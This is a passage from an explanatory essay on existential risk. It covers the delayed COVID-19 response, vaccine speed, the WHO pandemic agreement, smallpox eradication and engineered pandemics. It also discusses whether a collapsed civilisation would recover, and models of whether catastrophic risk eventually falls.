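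That estimate comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. In its model, an earlier lockdown cuts deaths in the first wave from 48,600 to 25,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400, while waiting another week raises them to 132,800. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* models bringing all the measures forward by a week, which saves about 34,000 lives and shortens the lockdown from 69 days to 35. In its summary, the inquiry said that modelling had "established" the figure of 23,000. In a letter to Britain's statistics regulator, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted that this was too definite.

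*Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) questions whether full lockdowns were needed to turn the waves of infection. In earlier work, Wood had used the dates of deaths to argue that infections in Britain were probably already falling before 23 March. If he is right, an earlier lockdown would have saved fewer lives than the models suggest, because the milder measures of 16 March had already done much to reduce infections. But those measures also came late. Hallett herself thinks that introducing them sooner might have made a lockdown unnecessary, so this dispute is mainly about which restrictions worked and does not support waiting.

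British governments then made many of the same mistakes in the autumn, even though they had far better tests and data. Hallett calls this inexcusable. Scotland was a partial exception. It acted quickly against local outbreaks and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. By 2021 all four governments had learned something. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* credits them with delaying their reopening when the Delta variant arrived, to give the vaccination programme more time.

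New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam acted quickly and contained the virus early. Several Asian governments had reorganised their health systems after the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a related disease that killed 774 people. Formal preparedness scores did not predict which countries would do well, and the United States had the top score on one index. Slow responses are therefore not inevitable, but containing the virus in one country offers limited protection if it keeps returning from others.

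WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that 22.1 million more people died between 2020 and 2023 than would have in normal times, about 0.3% of humanity. Countries reported only 7.0 million deaths from COVID-19. The difference includes unrecognised COVID-19 deaths and deaths from other causes, such as disrupted medical care. The estimate is uncertain, and WHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) gave a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million for 2020 and 2021. Nearly half of the 22.1 million excess deaths occurred in 2021, when vaccines already existed.

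### Vaccines in eleven months

Before COVID-19, vaccines had usually taken decades to develop. Ord gives ten years as the previous record, though the mumps vaccine of 1967 is usually said to have taken about four. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a foundation that pays for vaccine research, was backing the first COVID-19 candidates by 20 January 2020, when the world had fewer than 600 known cases. Britain began vaccinating people on 8 December, eleven months after the virus's genome became public. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year of use.

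Researchers drew on decades of work on HIV, Ebola and cancer, and governments spent heavily. One American agency had committed $14 billion to vaccines, treatments and tests by November 2020. Countries did much worse at sharing the results. By May 2021 several rich countries had ordered enough doses to cover their populations twice over, while fewer than 1% of people in the poorest countries had received one. Early in the pandemic, 75 countries had also restricted exports of medical supplies.

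The economist Scott Barrett has explained why some global tasks are much easier than others. Inventing a vaccine takes only one successful team, which a single government can fund on its own, but containing a virus requires nearly every government to act, and the least careful one can undo the efforts of the rest. The speed of the vaccine research is therefore good evidence that humanity can solve technical problems under pressure, but little evidence of how well it can handle dangers that require many governments to show restraint at the same time.

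### Why governments wait

Preparing for pandemics is a *public good*: everyone benefits from it, whether or not they helped to pay. In 2016 a commission proposed that the world spend an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparations, and compared this with a scenario in which pandemics cost more than $6 trillion over the century, or about $60 billion a year. If the spending prevented all of that loss, the world would gain more than thirteen times what it spent. But a country with 5% of the world economy would save only about $3 billion a year, so it would lose money by paying for everything itself. It does better if other countries pay, and they can reason the same way.

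Free-riding can't be the whole explanation, because even a selfish American government had good reason to prepare more than it did. The United States has about a quarter of the world economy, so on the same figures it would save $15 billion a year and could have paid the entire bill alone and still come out ahead. The commission's scenario also turned out to be too mild, since the panel expected COVID-19 to cost $22 trillion in lost output by 2025.

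Governments that report outbreaks promptly often suffer for it. In November 2021 South African scientists reported the Omicron variant, and within days dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Officials who expect such bans have a reason to wait for more evidence before reporting an outbreak. Local officials may also fear their superiors. In January 2020 the police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues about the new disease.

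Acting also has certain and immediate costs, while its benefits are invisible if it works. Wood and colleagues estimate that Britain's measures saved at most three million years of life and cost the economy £1 trillion or more. That is over £300,000 per year of life, more than ten times what the health service will normally pay per year of life for a new drug. Their calculation is harsh on the measures, because an uncontrolled epidemic would also have badly damaged the economy. But it shows why a cautious minister might hesitate, and why it is so valuable to act early, while mild measures may still be enough.

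Public attention fades quickly as well. After each outbreak, governments tend to spend generously for a few years and then lose interest, which the panel calls a cycle of panic and neglect. Many people in biosecurity expected the same after COVID-19 and planned how to protect new funding from later cuts, but Ord reports that there was hardly any. Spending on defences against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States.

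In his book, Ord expected a clear and present danger to unite people. He now thinks such unity lasts only a few months. People pulled together at first but soon divided along existing national and party lines, and he concludes that governments must make good use of the period before this happens. His observation is troubling for the survival of civilisation, since a severe pandemic could last for years.

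### A treaty still missing its annex

In May 2021 the independent panel asked governments to adopt a convention on pandemics within six months. According to the WHO, its members adopted the legally binding Pandemic Agreement four years later, on 20 May 2025. Countries cannot begin to ratify it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens and the vaccines that come from them. They missed their first deadline for the annex, May 2026, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) says they now intend to finish it by May 2027.

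The annex is difficult to negotiate because countries have different interests. Researchers need samples of dangerous new microbes quickly, wherever they appear. Poorer countries often supply these samples but may be unable to buy the vaccines that companies make from them. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing its bird flu samples for this reason. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO a fifth of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produced during a pandemic, and would donate at least half of that share.

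Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that in September delegates were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. Some saw no reason to rush, given what was at stake. But Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who had co-chaired the earlier talks, warns in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) that long negotiations lose the diplomats and experts who understand them. Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026) reports that she has since joined the leadership of the annex talks.

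In January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The WHO lost its largest funder, and the agreement now lacks a country that was central to developing the COVID-19 vaccines. Other countries have continued. *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval* (Fletcher, 2026) describes a further statement of intent, though such declarations do not bind governments.

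A finished agreement could get samples to laboratories sooner and vaccines to more people. It would do much less to prevent delays like that of February 2020, when governments had the virus's genome and a formal warning but still waited, because it gives the WHO no power to order any country to act.

### How the world got rid of smallpox

Smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it, and perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the WHO eradicate it. The campaign made limited progress until 1967, when the WHO gave it a proper budget and put the American doctor Donald Henderson in charge. The disease was then infecting 10 to 15 million people a year. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and health workers traced each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it. The last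 natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

The two superpowers cooperated to eradicate smallpox while aiming thousands of nuclear weapons at each other, which is strong evidence that rival governments can work together against a common danger. They had good reason to finish, because every country could stop vaccinating once the disease was gone. The campaign cost about $300 million, roughly what the United States had been spending every two years to keep smallpox out.

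But smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate. It had no animal host, its rash made patients easy to find, and one dose of vaccine gave long protection. The vaccine had also existed since 1796. Eradication shows that governments can cooperate patiently against a familiar disease, but a new pandemic requires them to cooperate within weeks.

### Whether a deadlier disease would bring a faster response

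A more frightening disease might make governments act sooner. Suppose they always lock down when 10 people a day are dying. If the disease kills one in 100 of those infected, 10 deaths a day result from about 1,000 infections a day. If it kills one in ten, they result from about 100. The deadlier disease therefore infects a tenth as many people before the lockdown, and kills about the same number in total. If infections double every 2.5 days, the lockdown would come about eight days sooner for the deadlier disease.

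This reassuring result no longer holds if the disease takes much longer to kill. For every extra week between infection and death, seven times as many people would be infected before anybody reacted. HIV kills nearly everyone who goes untreated, yet it spread for decades before doctors described AIDS in 1981, and it has since killed more than 40 million people. SARS killed about a tenth of the people known to have caught it, but it was much easier to contain because patients did not pass it on until several days after they fell ill.

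A deadlier disease could also overwhelm the response. During COVID-19, lower-paid workers kept food, transport and deliveries going while others stayed at home, and at least 17,000 health workers died in the first year. If going to work carried a 10% or 20% risk of death, many more people would refuse. Hospitals would lose staff when they most needed them, and a lockdown can't last long without food and electricity. Governments could keep essential workers safe with good masks and protective suits, but in March 2020 manufacturers could meet only about 60% of demand for this equipment.

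The slow response to COVID-19 is fairly weak evidence about how governments would handle a much worse pandemic, because a government capable of containing one might well have been slow against a disease that seemed mild to most of its citizens. Suppose someone thinks governments are equally likely to contain the worse pandemic or fail to. If governments capable of containing it had a 60% chance of being slow against COVID-19, and governments incapable of it had a 95% chance, the slow response should raise the estimated chance of failure from 50% to about 61%. These percentages are guesses, but for the same reason the evidence can't justify a much larger change.

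### Why engineered pandemics worry researchers more than natural ones

A natural disease is unlikely to kill everyone. A microbe that kills its hosts quickly has less time to spread, and as people die or avoid each other, it runs out of new hosts. People also vary in their resistance, and some live in very remote places. In 1950, Australia released a virus to control its rabbits. At first the virus killed more than 99% of those infected, but within a few years milder strains had taken over and the surviving rabbits were becoming resistant.

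One exception among animals is a fungus that attacks frogs and other amphibians. It has probably wiped out about 90 species, partly because it infects hundreds and can persist in one while it destroys another. Humanity's long survival suggests that such diseases are rare among people, though air travel has removed some of the protection that distance gave.

Natural disease has been more dangerous to societies than to the human species. In the sixteenth century, epidemics from Europe, combined with conquest and forced labour, killed most of the native population of the Americas and helped bring down the Aztec and Inca empires. A repeat is less likely today because populations are less isolated from each other's diseases, and there would be no healthy outsiders to invade. But a disease as deadly as smallpox that spread as fast as COVID-19 might still cause some countries to collapse.

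Ord rates engineered pandemics 300 times as likely as natural ones to cause an existential catastrophe. In nature, microbes that spread well leave more descendants, and the harm they do to their hosts is mostly a side effect. Someone designing a weapon would be trying to cause harm, so the history of natural disease is no reliable guide to the most harm they could do. More people are also acquiring the necessary skills, and Ord expects AI to increase their number further.

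History gives some reasons to be less worried. The Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons, in breach of a treaty it had signed in 1972, and never used them in a war. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and some trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s killed nobody. Few people want to kill everyone, and most who do lack the ability. But these cases mostly reflect how difficult the work was, and it is becoming easier.

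A laboratory accident could cause a disaster that nobody intended. The last person to die of smallpox, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, caught it in 1978, probably from a virus that escaped from a laboratory in her building. Ord is especially concerned about research that makes microbes more dangerous in order to study them. He wrote in early 2024 that credible investigations were about evenly split on whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. In 2025 a WHO advisory group found more support for an origin in animals, but said China had not provided the information needed to rule out an accident. The kind of research that worries Ord has continued much as before.

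### Defences that work before anyone decides to act

New technology could reduce the harm done by slow decisions. *Metagenomic sequencing* reads all the genetic material in a sample, from a patient or from sewage, and compares it with known organisms. It can find a microbe that nobody was looking for, whether natural or engineered, possibly before anyone has symptoms. If infections double every 2.5 days, an outbreak detected three weeks sooner would have about 340 times fewer infections when it was found.

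Ord thinks China would have recognised the threat in 2019 if it had had this technology, and would probably have acted quickly. The panel's chronology gives less reason for confidence. Doctors in Wuhan sent a sample to a private laboratory on 24 December, and commercial sequencing soon showed signs of a new virus resembling SARS, but the authorities did not confirm until 20 January that it was spreading between people. Routine sequencing might have caught the virus earlier, but someone would still have had to act on the result.

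Cleaner indoor air would slow an outbreak even if nobody responded to it. Ord notes that surprisingly few people caught COVID-19 on aeroplanes, largely because modern planes filter their air so well. Offices and schools could install similar filters, or use ultraviolet lamps that kill microbes and may be safe for skin and eyes. If cleaner air reduced the number of people each infected person infects from three to two, the simplest epidemic models predict that the growth rate would halve, so infections would double every 5 days instead of every 2.5. A week's delay would then multiply infections by about 2.6 instead of 7. Filters would also prevent colds and flu every winter, so a country would benefit from installing them even if no other country did.

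Vaccines could come faster too. CEPI and several governments aim to produce one within 100 days of identifying a new threat, less than a third of the time it took for COVID-19. But in August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the type developed fastest for COVID-19. Even 100 days would be too long without other defences. If a disease kept spreading as fast as COVID-19 did at first, a single infection would reach everyone on Earth after 33 doublings, or about 82 days. In practice the spread would slow well before then, but most people would probably have caught the disease before the first dose was ready.

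## Whether a collapsed civilisation would recover

A pandemic, a nuclear war or a run of failed harvests could cause industrial society to collapse, but not necessarily permanently. A thousand-year gap would take up only 0.1% of a million-year future, so civilisation's long-term survival depends mainly on whether people would ever rebuild.

The annual risk that civilisation ends permanently is the annual risk of collapse multiplied by the chance that it never recovers. Suppose civilisation collapses a hundred times in a million years. If it had a 99% chance of recovering each time, it would have a 37% chance of recovering every time. If it had a 90% chance each time, that would fall to 1 in 38,000. So even if civilisation would probably recover from the next collapse, it may not survive a million years of them.

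Very few people have studied the odds of recovery. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* introduces Rodriguez as perhaps the person who has spent the most time on it. Her main work on rebuilding is an unfinished draft from 2019 and 2020, which she later posted on the EA Forum with a warning that parts were probably wrong.

### What earlier collapses show

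The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century, and about a tenth of humanity. The philosopher William MacAskill uses it as evidence of civilisation's resilience. Europe's population recovered within two centuries, and the plague did little to slow technological progress. Some historians think it helped bring about industrialisation, because the shortage of workers raised wages and gave employers a reason to invent machines. But the economic historian Gregory Clark found that wages and rents returned to their earlier trends within a century. Unlike a nuclear war, the plague left fields, mills and tools intact.

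The fall of the western Roman Empire did more lasting damage. Rome's population, which had passed a million, shrank drastically in the fifth century and did not regain its peak until the 1930s. According to Rodriguez, builders mostly lost the ability to make concrete structures and did not regain it until 1824, although they could still study the Pantheon. But the eastern half of the empire survived, and scholars in Constantinople and the Islamic world kept copying Greek books that western Europe had lost.

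Other recoveries also depended on outsiders. After their palace societies fell around 1200 BC, the Greeks stopped writing for about four centuries, then adapted the Phoenician alphabet. Hiroshima had some trains running within days of the bomb and regained its population within a decade, but it had help from the rest of Japan.

Samuel Arbesman found in 2011 that 41 ancient empires had lasted about 220 years on average, and that their lifespans fitted a constant risk of ending, regardless of age. That would give an empire a 37% chance of ending in any century. In 2023 Marten Scheffer and colleagues examined more than 300 premodern states and found that the risk rose for roughly two centuries after a state was founded, then levelled off. These figures are weak evidence about technological civilisation, because a state can end when a neighbour conquers it, even if its people go on farming and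 trading as before.

Jehn (2024) looks instead at population in early farming regions, where it fell repeatedly and usually took 100 to 500 years to recover. He uses these recovery times as a rough guide to how long such societies needed to become more organised, though a population can also recover without any change in organisation.

The American anthropologist Joseph Tainter offered the best-known general explanation of collapse in 1988. He defines collapse as a rapid loss of social and political complexity, as Roman explains in *Theories and Models*. In his theory, societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, roads and rules, which all take resources to maintain. They tend to adopt the cheapest and most useful solutions first, so each later addition brings a smaller benefit. Rome's early conquests paid for themselves with plunder, for example, but later emperors had to pay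 for long frontiers out of taxes. Eventually a society has little in reserve. *The collapse of complex societies*, Butterick's review of Tainter's book, concludes that a bad enough shock will then inevitably bring it down. This claim is hard to test, because after any collapse one can say that the shock was bad enough.

If Tainter is right, a collapse can be a relief to people who were paying for a state that did little for them. Kemp (2025), in *Goliath's Curse*, reaches a similar view from a database of more than 440 societal lifespans over 5,000 years. He argues that the collapse of large, hierarchical states, which he calls "Goliaths", has often been better for ordinary people than for the richest 1%. Skeletons suggest, for instance, that western Europeans grew taller after Roman rule ended. But Kemp expects a modern global collapse to be long-lasting and worse than any before it.

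There is good reason to treat a modern collapse differently from past ones. Most people in past societies grew food and could carry on when the state disappeared, while most people today depend on distant farms, power stations and factories. People have repeatedly regained farming, towns and writing after losing them, but no collapse on record killed more than a fifth of humanity, brought down every region at once or left anyone needing to rebuild industry.

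### Enough people, and what they would have to know

The human species could regrow from very few survivors. In an earlier EA Forum post, Rodriguez puts the minimum at between 100 and 1,000 people. She notes that the ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. She thinks extinction would become more likely than not if the number of survivors fell somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

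Rodriguez's argument depends on the survivors being scattered. Suppose eight million people are left, in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. She acknowledges that this assumes the groups' fates are independent. A decade of cold and darkness would threaten them all together, so the true chance of extinction would be higher, though the 99% is already very pessimistic.

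Industry needs far more people than survival does, because some people have to mine, smelt, build and teach while others grow the food. The world had about 800 million people when Britain began to industrialise. If a disaster killed 99% of humanity, 80 million would remain. If their population grew by 1% a year, it would reach 800 million in about 230 years. At 0.1% a year, which is still faster than the world's population usually grew before 1700, it would take about 2,300 years.

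The faster rate may be realistic if survivors remember that germs cause disease. Boiled water, soap, latrines and a drink of sugar and salt for people with diarrhoea would save many children, all without factories. Survivors could also start farming again. For fertiliser, Rodriguez, drawing on the British scientist Lewis Dartnell, suggests wood ash for potassium, manure for nitrogen and crushed bones for phosphorus. Seeds could be more of a problem. Much modern maize is hybrid, and its saved seeds grow poorly, so farmers would need older varieties. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault holds more than a million samples, but it is on an Arctic island that survivors without ships could not reach.

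Books should help a great deal with recovery. The world has about 2.6 million libraries. Rodriguez counts around 80,000 of them in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where paper can last for centuries. As soon as the Second World War ended, James Conant, the president of Harvard and a leader of the Manhattan Project, worried that civilisation's records could be lost. He asked his chief librarian to look into microfilming the essential ones and burying copies around the country. They dropped the plan, partly because they expected the libraries of small university towns to survive anyway.

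Skills that people learn by practice are easier to lose. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has argued that in a small population, most pupils end up slightly less skilled than their teachers, and too few are good enough to make up for the decline. The people of the Torres Islands in the Pacific, for example, forgot how to build seagoing canoes. Blanco and colleagues argue that a store of knowledge is useless to people who cannot interpret it, and suggest drawing on research into how to warn distant generations about buried nuclear waste.

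Survivors would probably find metal more easily than early civilisations did, because people have already mined and refined enormous amounts of iron, copper and aluminium, much of which would lie in ruined cities. In the 1980s an American machinist built a complete metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. Salvaged parts could also save a lot of time. Craftsmen took two or three centuries to perfect the first precise metal screw, but a survivor who found one could use it to cut others. Some raw materials, such as sulphur, would be scarcer because miners have emptied most of the easily reached volcanic deposits. Survivors could get sulphur from the common mineral pyrite, but they would need to know some chemistry.

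### Whether industry could restart without easy coal

The strongest physical reason to doubt that a collapsed civilisation would recover is that industrial society has burned the fuel that was easiest to reach. British miners began with coal near the surface, and used it to power the engines and make the iron that let later miners go deeper. A society starting again would find mostly deep or remote seams. *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (Dartnell, 2015) sets out the problem in detail.

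Wood is the obvious substitute for coal, but growing it takes land. Dartnell calculates that a hectare of coppice, woodland that people cut and let regrow, yields as much energy in a year as five to ten tonnes of coal. Britain mined about 50 million tonnes in 1850. Replacing that with wood would have taken five to ten million hectares, roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the country, on top of the farmland needed to feed a growing population. But in 1750 Britain mined only about five million tonnes, which wood from 2 to 4% of its land could have replaced. A shortage of coal would therefore have done more to limit the growth of British industry than to prevent it from starting.

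Rodriguez replies that plenty of accessible coal remains. The North Antelope Rochelle open-pit mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tons in 2018, double Britain's output in 1850. This is a good answer if the collapse comes soon, but a weaker one if it comes after another century of mining. Removing the rock above the coal would also be slow without modern machines and explosives. Rodriguez accepts that repeated collapses might exhaust the remaining coal.

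Survivors could generate electricity without burning anything. Dartnell imagines them connecting generators to windmills and waterwheels, and building electric trains and trams. In one test that Rodriguez cites, a traditional windmill fitted with a generator produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, a little over half of all the energy an average American uses. Heating blast furnaces, cement kilns and glassworks would be harder, because they need very high temperatures, which are difficult to reach with mirrors and sunlight. Charcoal burns hot enough. Sweden exported large quantities of charcoal-smelted iron in the eighteenth century, and Brazil still makes some of its iron with charcoal.

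Dartnell concludes that an industrial revolution without coal would be "at a minimum, very difficult", and would be most likely in places with both forests and fast rivers, such as Scandinavia or Canada. The lack of coal seems more likely to keep industry slow, small and confined to a few regions than to prevent it. Survivors would also know that generators work, which nobody knew in 1750.

MacAskill has proposed buying a coal mine to keep its coal in the ground, which would limit warming and preserve a reserve for rebuilding. *Should we buy coal mines?* finds that a twenty-year lease on North Antelope Rochelle would cost more than $6 billion, and that American law does not let owners of coal leases on federal land leave them unused. One commenter on the essay guessed that industry would have a 5% chance of never returning after a collapse, and that doubling the fossil fuel left in the ground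 would lower this only to about 4.75%. Someone convinced by Dartnell's argument would expect a much larger effect.

### Whether industry would arise a second time

Even with enough fuel, people might not industrialise. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* discusses the philosopher Karim Jebari's point that many separate societies took up farming, but only one started an industrial revolution. China and Bengal seem to have had most of the supposed ingredients, so Britain may have industrialised by luck.

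Rodriguez answers that trade already connected much of the world by the eighteenth century, so once Britain had industrialised, others copied it before they had the chance to industrialise independently. She is right that a single case tells us little about how likely industrialisation is. Song China had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery by about 1100. This could be evidence that industry nearly arose much earlier, or that even a very inventive society usually stops short of it.

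She nevertheless tries to estimate how long recovery would take. She assumes that survivors would return to farming quickly, and that without any help from the past, industry would follow after 10,000 years on average, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky. She then estimates how much faster things would go for people who inherit the remains of an industrial society:

| What survivors would inherit | Effect on the speed of recovery |
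|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover equipment | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge from books and objects | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors would make recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast as the first time. That gives 100 to 3,700 years on the hopeful assumption about Britain, and 1,000 to 33,000 on the pessimistic one. The result depends mostly on the estimate for institutions and values, which Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without that row, recovery would be 0.5 to 9 times as fast, and would take roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years on the hopeful assumption. Respect for experiment and property rights might well survive a disaster that killed most people, but violent competition for food could also destroy them.

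Jehn instead uses historical transitions to estimate that going from foraging to modern civilisation would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Survivors who kept farming would have a head start of at least a few centuries.

Rodriguez also puts the odds of eventual recovery between 97% and 99.99%. She calculates the chance that humanity would avoid extinction from natural causes for as long as rebuilding takes, using the limit on natural extinction risk from the record of the genus *Homo*. The calculation assumes that people will rebuild if they have enough time, which Jebari doubts, and it leaves out nuclear weapons and pathogens that might survive the collapse. The figures therefore suggest that humanity would probably survive natural risks long enough for a slow recovery, but they can't show that recovery is 97% likely.

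MacAskill is optimistic about recovery. If 99% of people died, the population would fall to its level in 2500 BC, but the survivors would have machines to take apart, libraries to read and probably some engineers and chemists among them. This is a strong argument that they would not have to repeat the whole of history. It is most persuasive for the first generation, while those engineers are alive and the machines still run.

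Since writing her draft, Rodriguez has come to think that permanent stagnation is more likely, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to today's level for hundreds of thousands of years. She is less worried that survivors would reject technology, because stagnation would be permanent only if every group kept rejecting it.

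Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, considers unrecoverable collapse unlikely but impossible to rule out. He thinks the ethics and politics that would dominate the rebuilt world matter more. A brutal dictatorship, for example, might rebuild industry and then never lose power.

### A model of repeated collapse

Blanco and colleagues built their model of collapsing and recovering societies partly to study how often a distant observer could detect a civilisation. The model has two variables, a level of technology T and a stock of resources R, which starts at R₀. In every active year, T grows by a fixed amount r and R shrinks by a fixed amount δ.

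A civilisation collapses when its resources run out or when a random disaster strikes, which has probability h each year. Its technology then falls to a fraction c of its previous level, and its resources fall to zero. Nothing changes for a set number of years, after which resources return to a fraction f of their original amount and growth resumes. A civilisation counts as active whenever it has any resources left.

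Blanco and colleagues ran this 200 times for each of their ten futures, varying most of the numbers slightly between runs. The futures differ in who governs and how scarce resources are. These six show the range:

| Scenario | Starting stock | Used per year | Share of stock restored | Years of recovery | Share of 1,000 years active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | 2,400 | 0 | – | – | 100% |
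| Transhumanism | 2,500 | 0.1 | 80% | 20 | 99% |
| Deus Ex Machina | 900 | 1.3 | 35% | 70 | 91% |
| Ouroboros | 800 | 1.3 | 35% | 70 | 87% |
| Restoration | 400 | 1.5 | 20% | 60 | 57% |
| Living with the Land | 600 | 2.5 | 10% | 100 | 38% |

Living with the Land has no random disasters, so anyone can check it by hand. Its stock of 600 units lasts 240 years. A century of recovery then restores only 60 units, enough for 24 years. After that, the society alternates between 100 inactive years and 24 active ones, and is active for 384 of the 1,000 years in total.

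Small changes to this example show why the rate of resource use and the share of resources restored matter. If half the stock came back instead of a tenth, the society would be active 60% of the time. Halving its resource use instead would raise its active time to 62%, while halving the recovery period would raise it only to 48%. Blanco and colleagues find the same two factors most important in six of the seven futures that always collapse. In the seventh, Sword of Damocles, the society has a large stock and a 1 in 200 chance of disaster every year, and that chance matters most.

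The model can show what follows from a set of assumptions, but nobody has measured the numbers in it. Blanco and colleagues say that the values they tied to forms of government are "not based on empirical observation". In six of the seven collapsing futures, the stock is too small to last 1,000 years at the chosen rate of use. Golden Age uses up nothing and faces no disasters, so it cannot collapse. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that real societies find new resources and substitutes.

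For recovery, it matters more that technology affects nothing else in the model. A society that has just lost 80% of its technology counts as fully active once its resources return, even if it could no longer build a power station. Each recovery also restores the same amount of resources, though real survivors would find less easily mined coal and ore after each collapse.

Above all, recovery never fails in the model. The society called Living with the Land recovers six times in 1,000 years. If each recovery had a 90% chance of success, the society would have a 53% chance of completing all six.

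## Whether the danger is temporary

A society that keeps suffering disasters will eventually fail to recover from one, however good it is at rebuilding, so a long future depends on the danger falling. The *time of perils* hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity survives until then. The phrase comes from Carl Sagan, who in 1994 imagined intelligent beings on many worlds discovering sciences that can save or take lives on a vast scale, with only some learning to limit the use of those sciences in time.

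The danger has to pass quickly. If the risk stays at 1 in 6 per century for two centuries, humanity has a 69% chance of surviving them. If it stays there for ten centuries, the chance is 16%, and for fifty it is about 1 in 9,000. The risk after that also has to be tiny, no more than about 1 in 14,000 per century for an even chance of lasting a million years. And it has to stay low. If the risk returned to 1 in 6 for just one century in every ten, humanity would have only a 16% chance of lasting 10,000 years, even if the other ninety centuries were safe.

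### Wisdom and power

Sagan thought humanity had become powerful without becoming equally wise, and would destroy itself if that continued. Ord takes up the idea in his 2020 book, comparing humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. He thinks a civilisation could become much more patient even if its citizens did not, because a group can have qualities that its members lack.

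In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objects that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why humanity would grow wiser so quickly, or how this would reduce the risk so much. He takes the example of uniting all countries under one government. A country with 5% of the world's people has about a twentieth of the world's interest in preventing extinction, so a world government would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent it. If the risk fell in proportion, from 1 in 6 to 1 in 120 per century, humanity would still have less than a 50% chance of lasting 10,000 years. He also doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

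Risk does not necessarily fall in proportion to concern, however. Countries may do nothing about a danger while each waits for the others to pay, then remove it almost completely once they agree, as they did with smallpox and CFCs. Nuclear arms reduction was a more typical success. Governments cut their arsenals but did not eliminate them, and then let the last treaty expire. To end the time of perils, governments would have to deal with every serious danger, including any not yet invented.

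### Buying safety

Some economists expect the risk to fall even if people become no wiser. As a society gets richer, each extra purchase adds less to people's lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they become willing to spend more on safety. Some kinds of pollution have followed this pattern. American sulphur dioxide emissions, for example, rose with industry but have fallen by more than 90% since 1970. Economists call such a rise and fall an environmental *Kuznets curve*, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested a similar pattern for inequality.

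Aschenbrenner applied this reasoning to existential risk in 2020, and later revised the model with Trammell. In the version that Trammell and Aschenbrenner published in 2024, the level of technology, A, sets the most that society could consume, and it grows at a steady rate g. Society consumes a share x of that maximum and gives up the rest for safety, by banning dangerous products or paying for things such as disease detection. The hazard rate is

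δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here δ̄ is a constant, α measures how much technology raises the hazard, and β measures how much sacrifice lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, which means society can reduce the hazard by holding consumption steady and spending all further gains on safety. They also assume that β is greater than 1, so each sacrifice helps less than the one before. A planner chooses x at every moment to give people the best lives on average over time, with less weight on later years.

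At first the planner gives up nothing, because extra consumption is still worth a great deal, and the hazard rises with technology. Once society is rich enough, x starts to fall, and eventually so does the hazard. Whether it falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is greater than 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially, at the rate

g(β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1)

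If γ is greater than 1, the total hazard over all future time is finite, so humanity has a chance of never destroying itself. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, so catastrophe is eventually certain. If γ is less than 1, the hazard levels off above zero. Several economic studies put γ above 1.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world with a hazard of 0.1% per year today, technology growth of 2% a year and a γ of 1.5. The hazard peaks in about 25 years and eventually falls by 0.4% a year, which halves it about every 170 years. In the simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of never destroying itself, whereas a constant hazard of 0.1% per year would leave it a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting even 10,000 years. They chose some of the numbers to make the example clear, so the 65% is not a forecast. But the simulation shows that a slow decline in the hazard could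 be enough for humanity to survive if it began soon.

It would also take enormous sacrifices. In the long run of this simulation, x, the share of potential consumption that society actually consumes, falls by 1.2% a year. After a century, society would be giving up about 70% of what it could consume, although people would still be getting richer. Ord estimated in 2020 that the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the total effort is much larger, because regulations also cost money, but it is still far below 70%.

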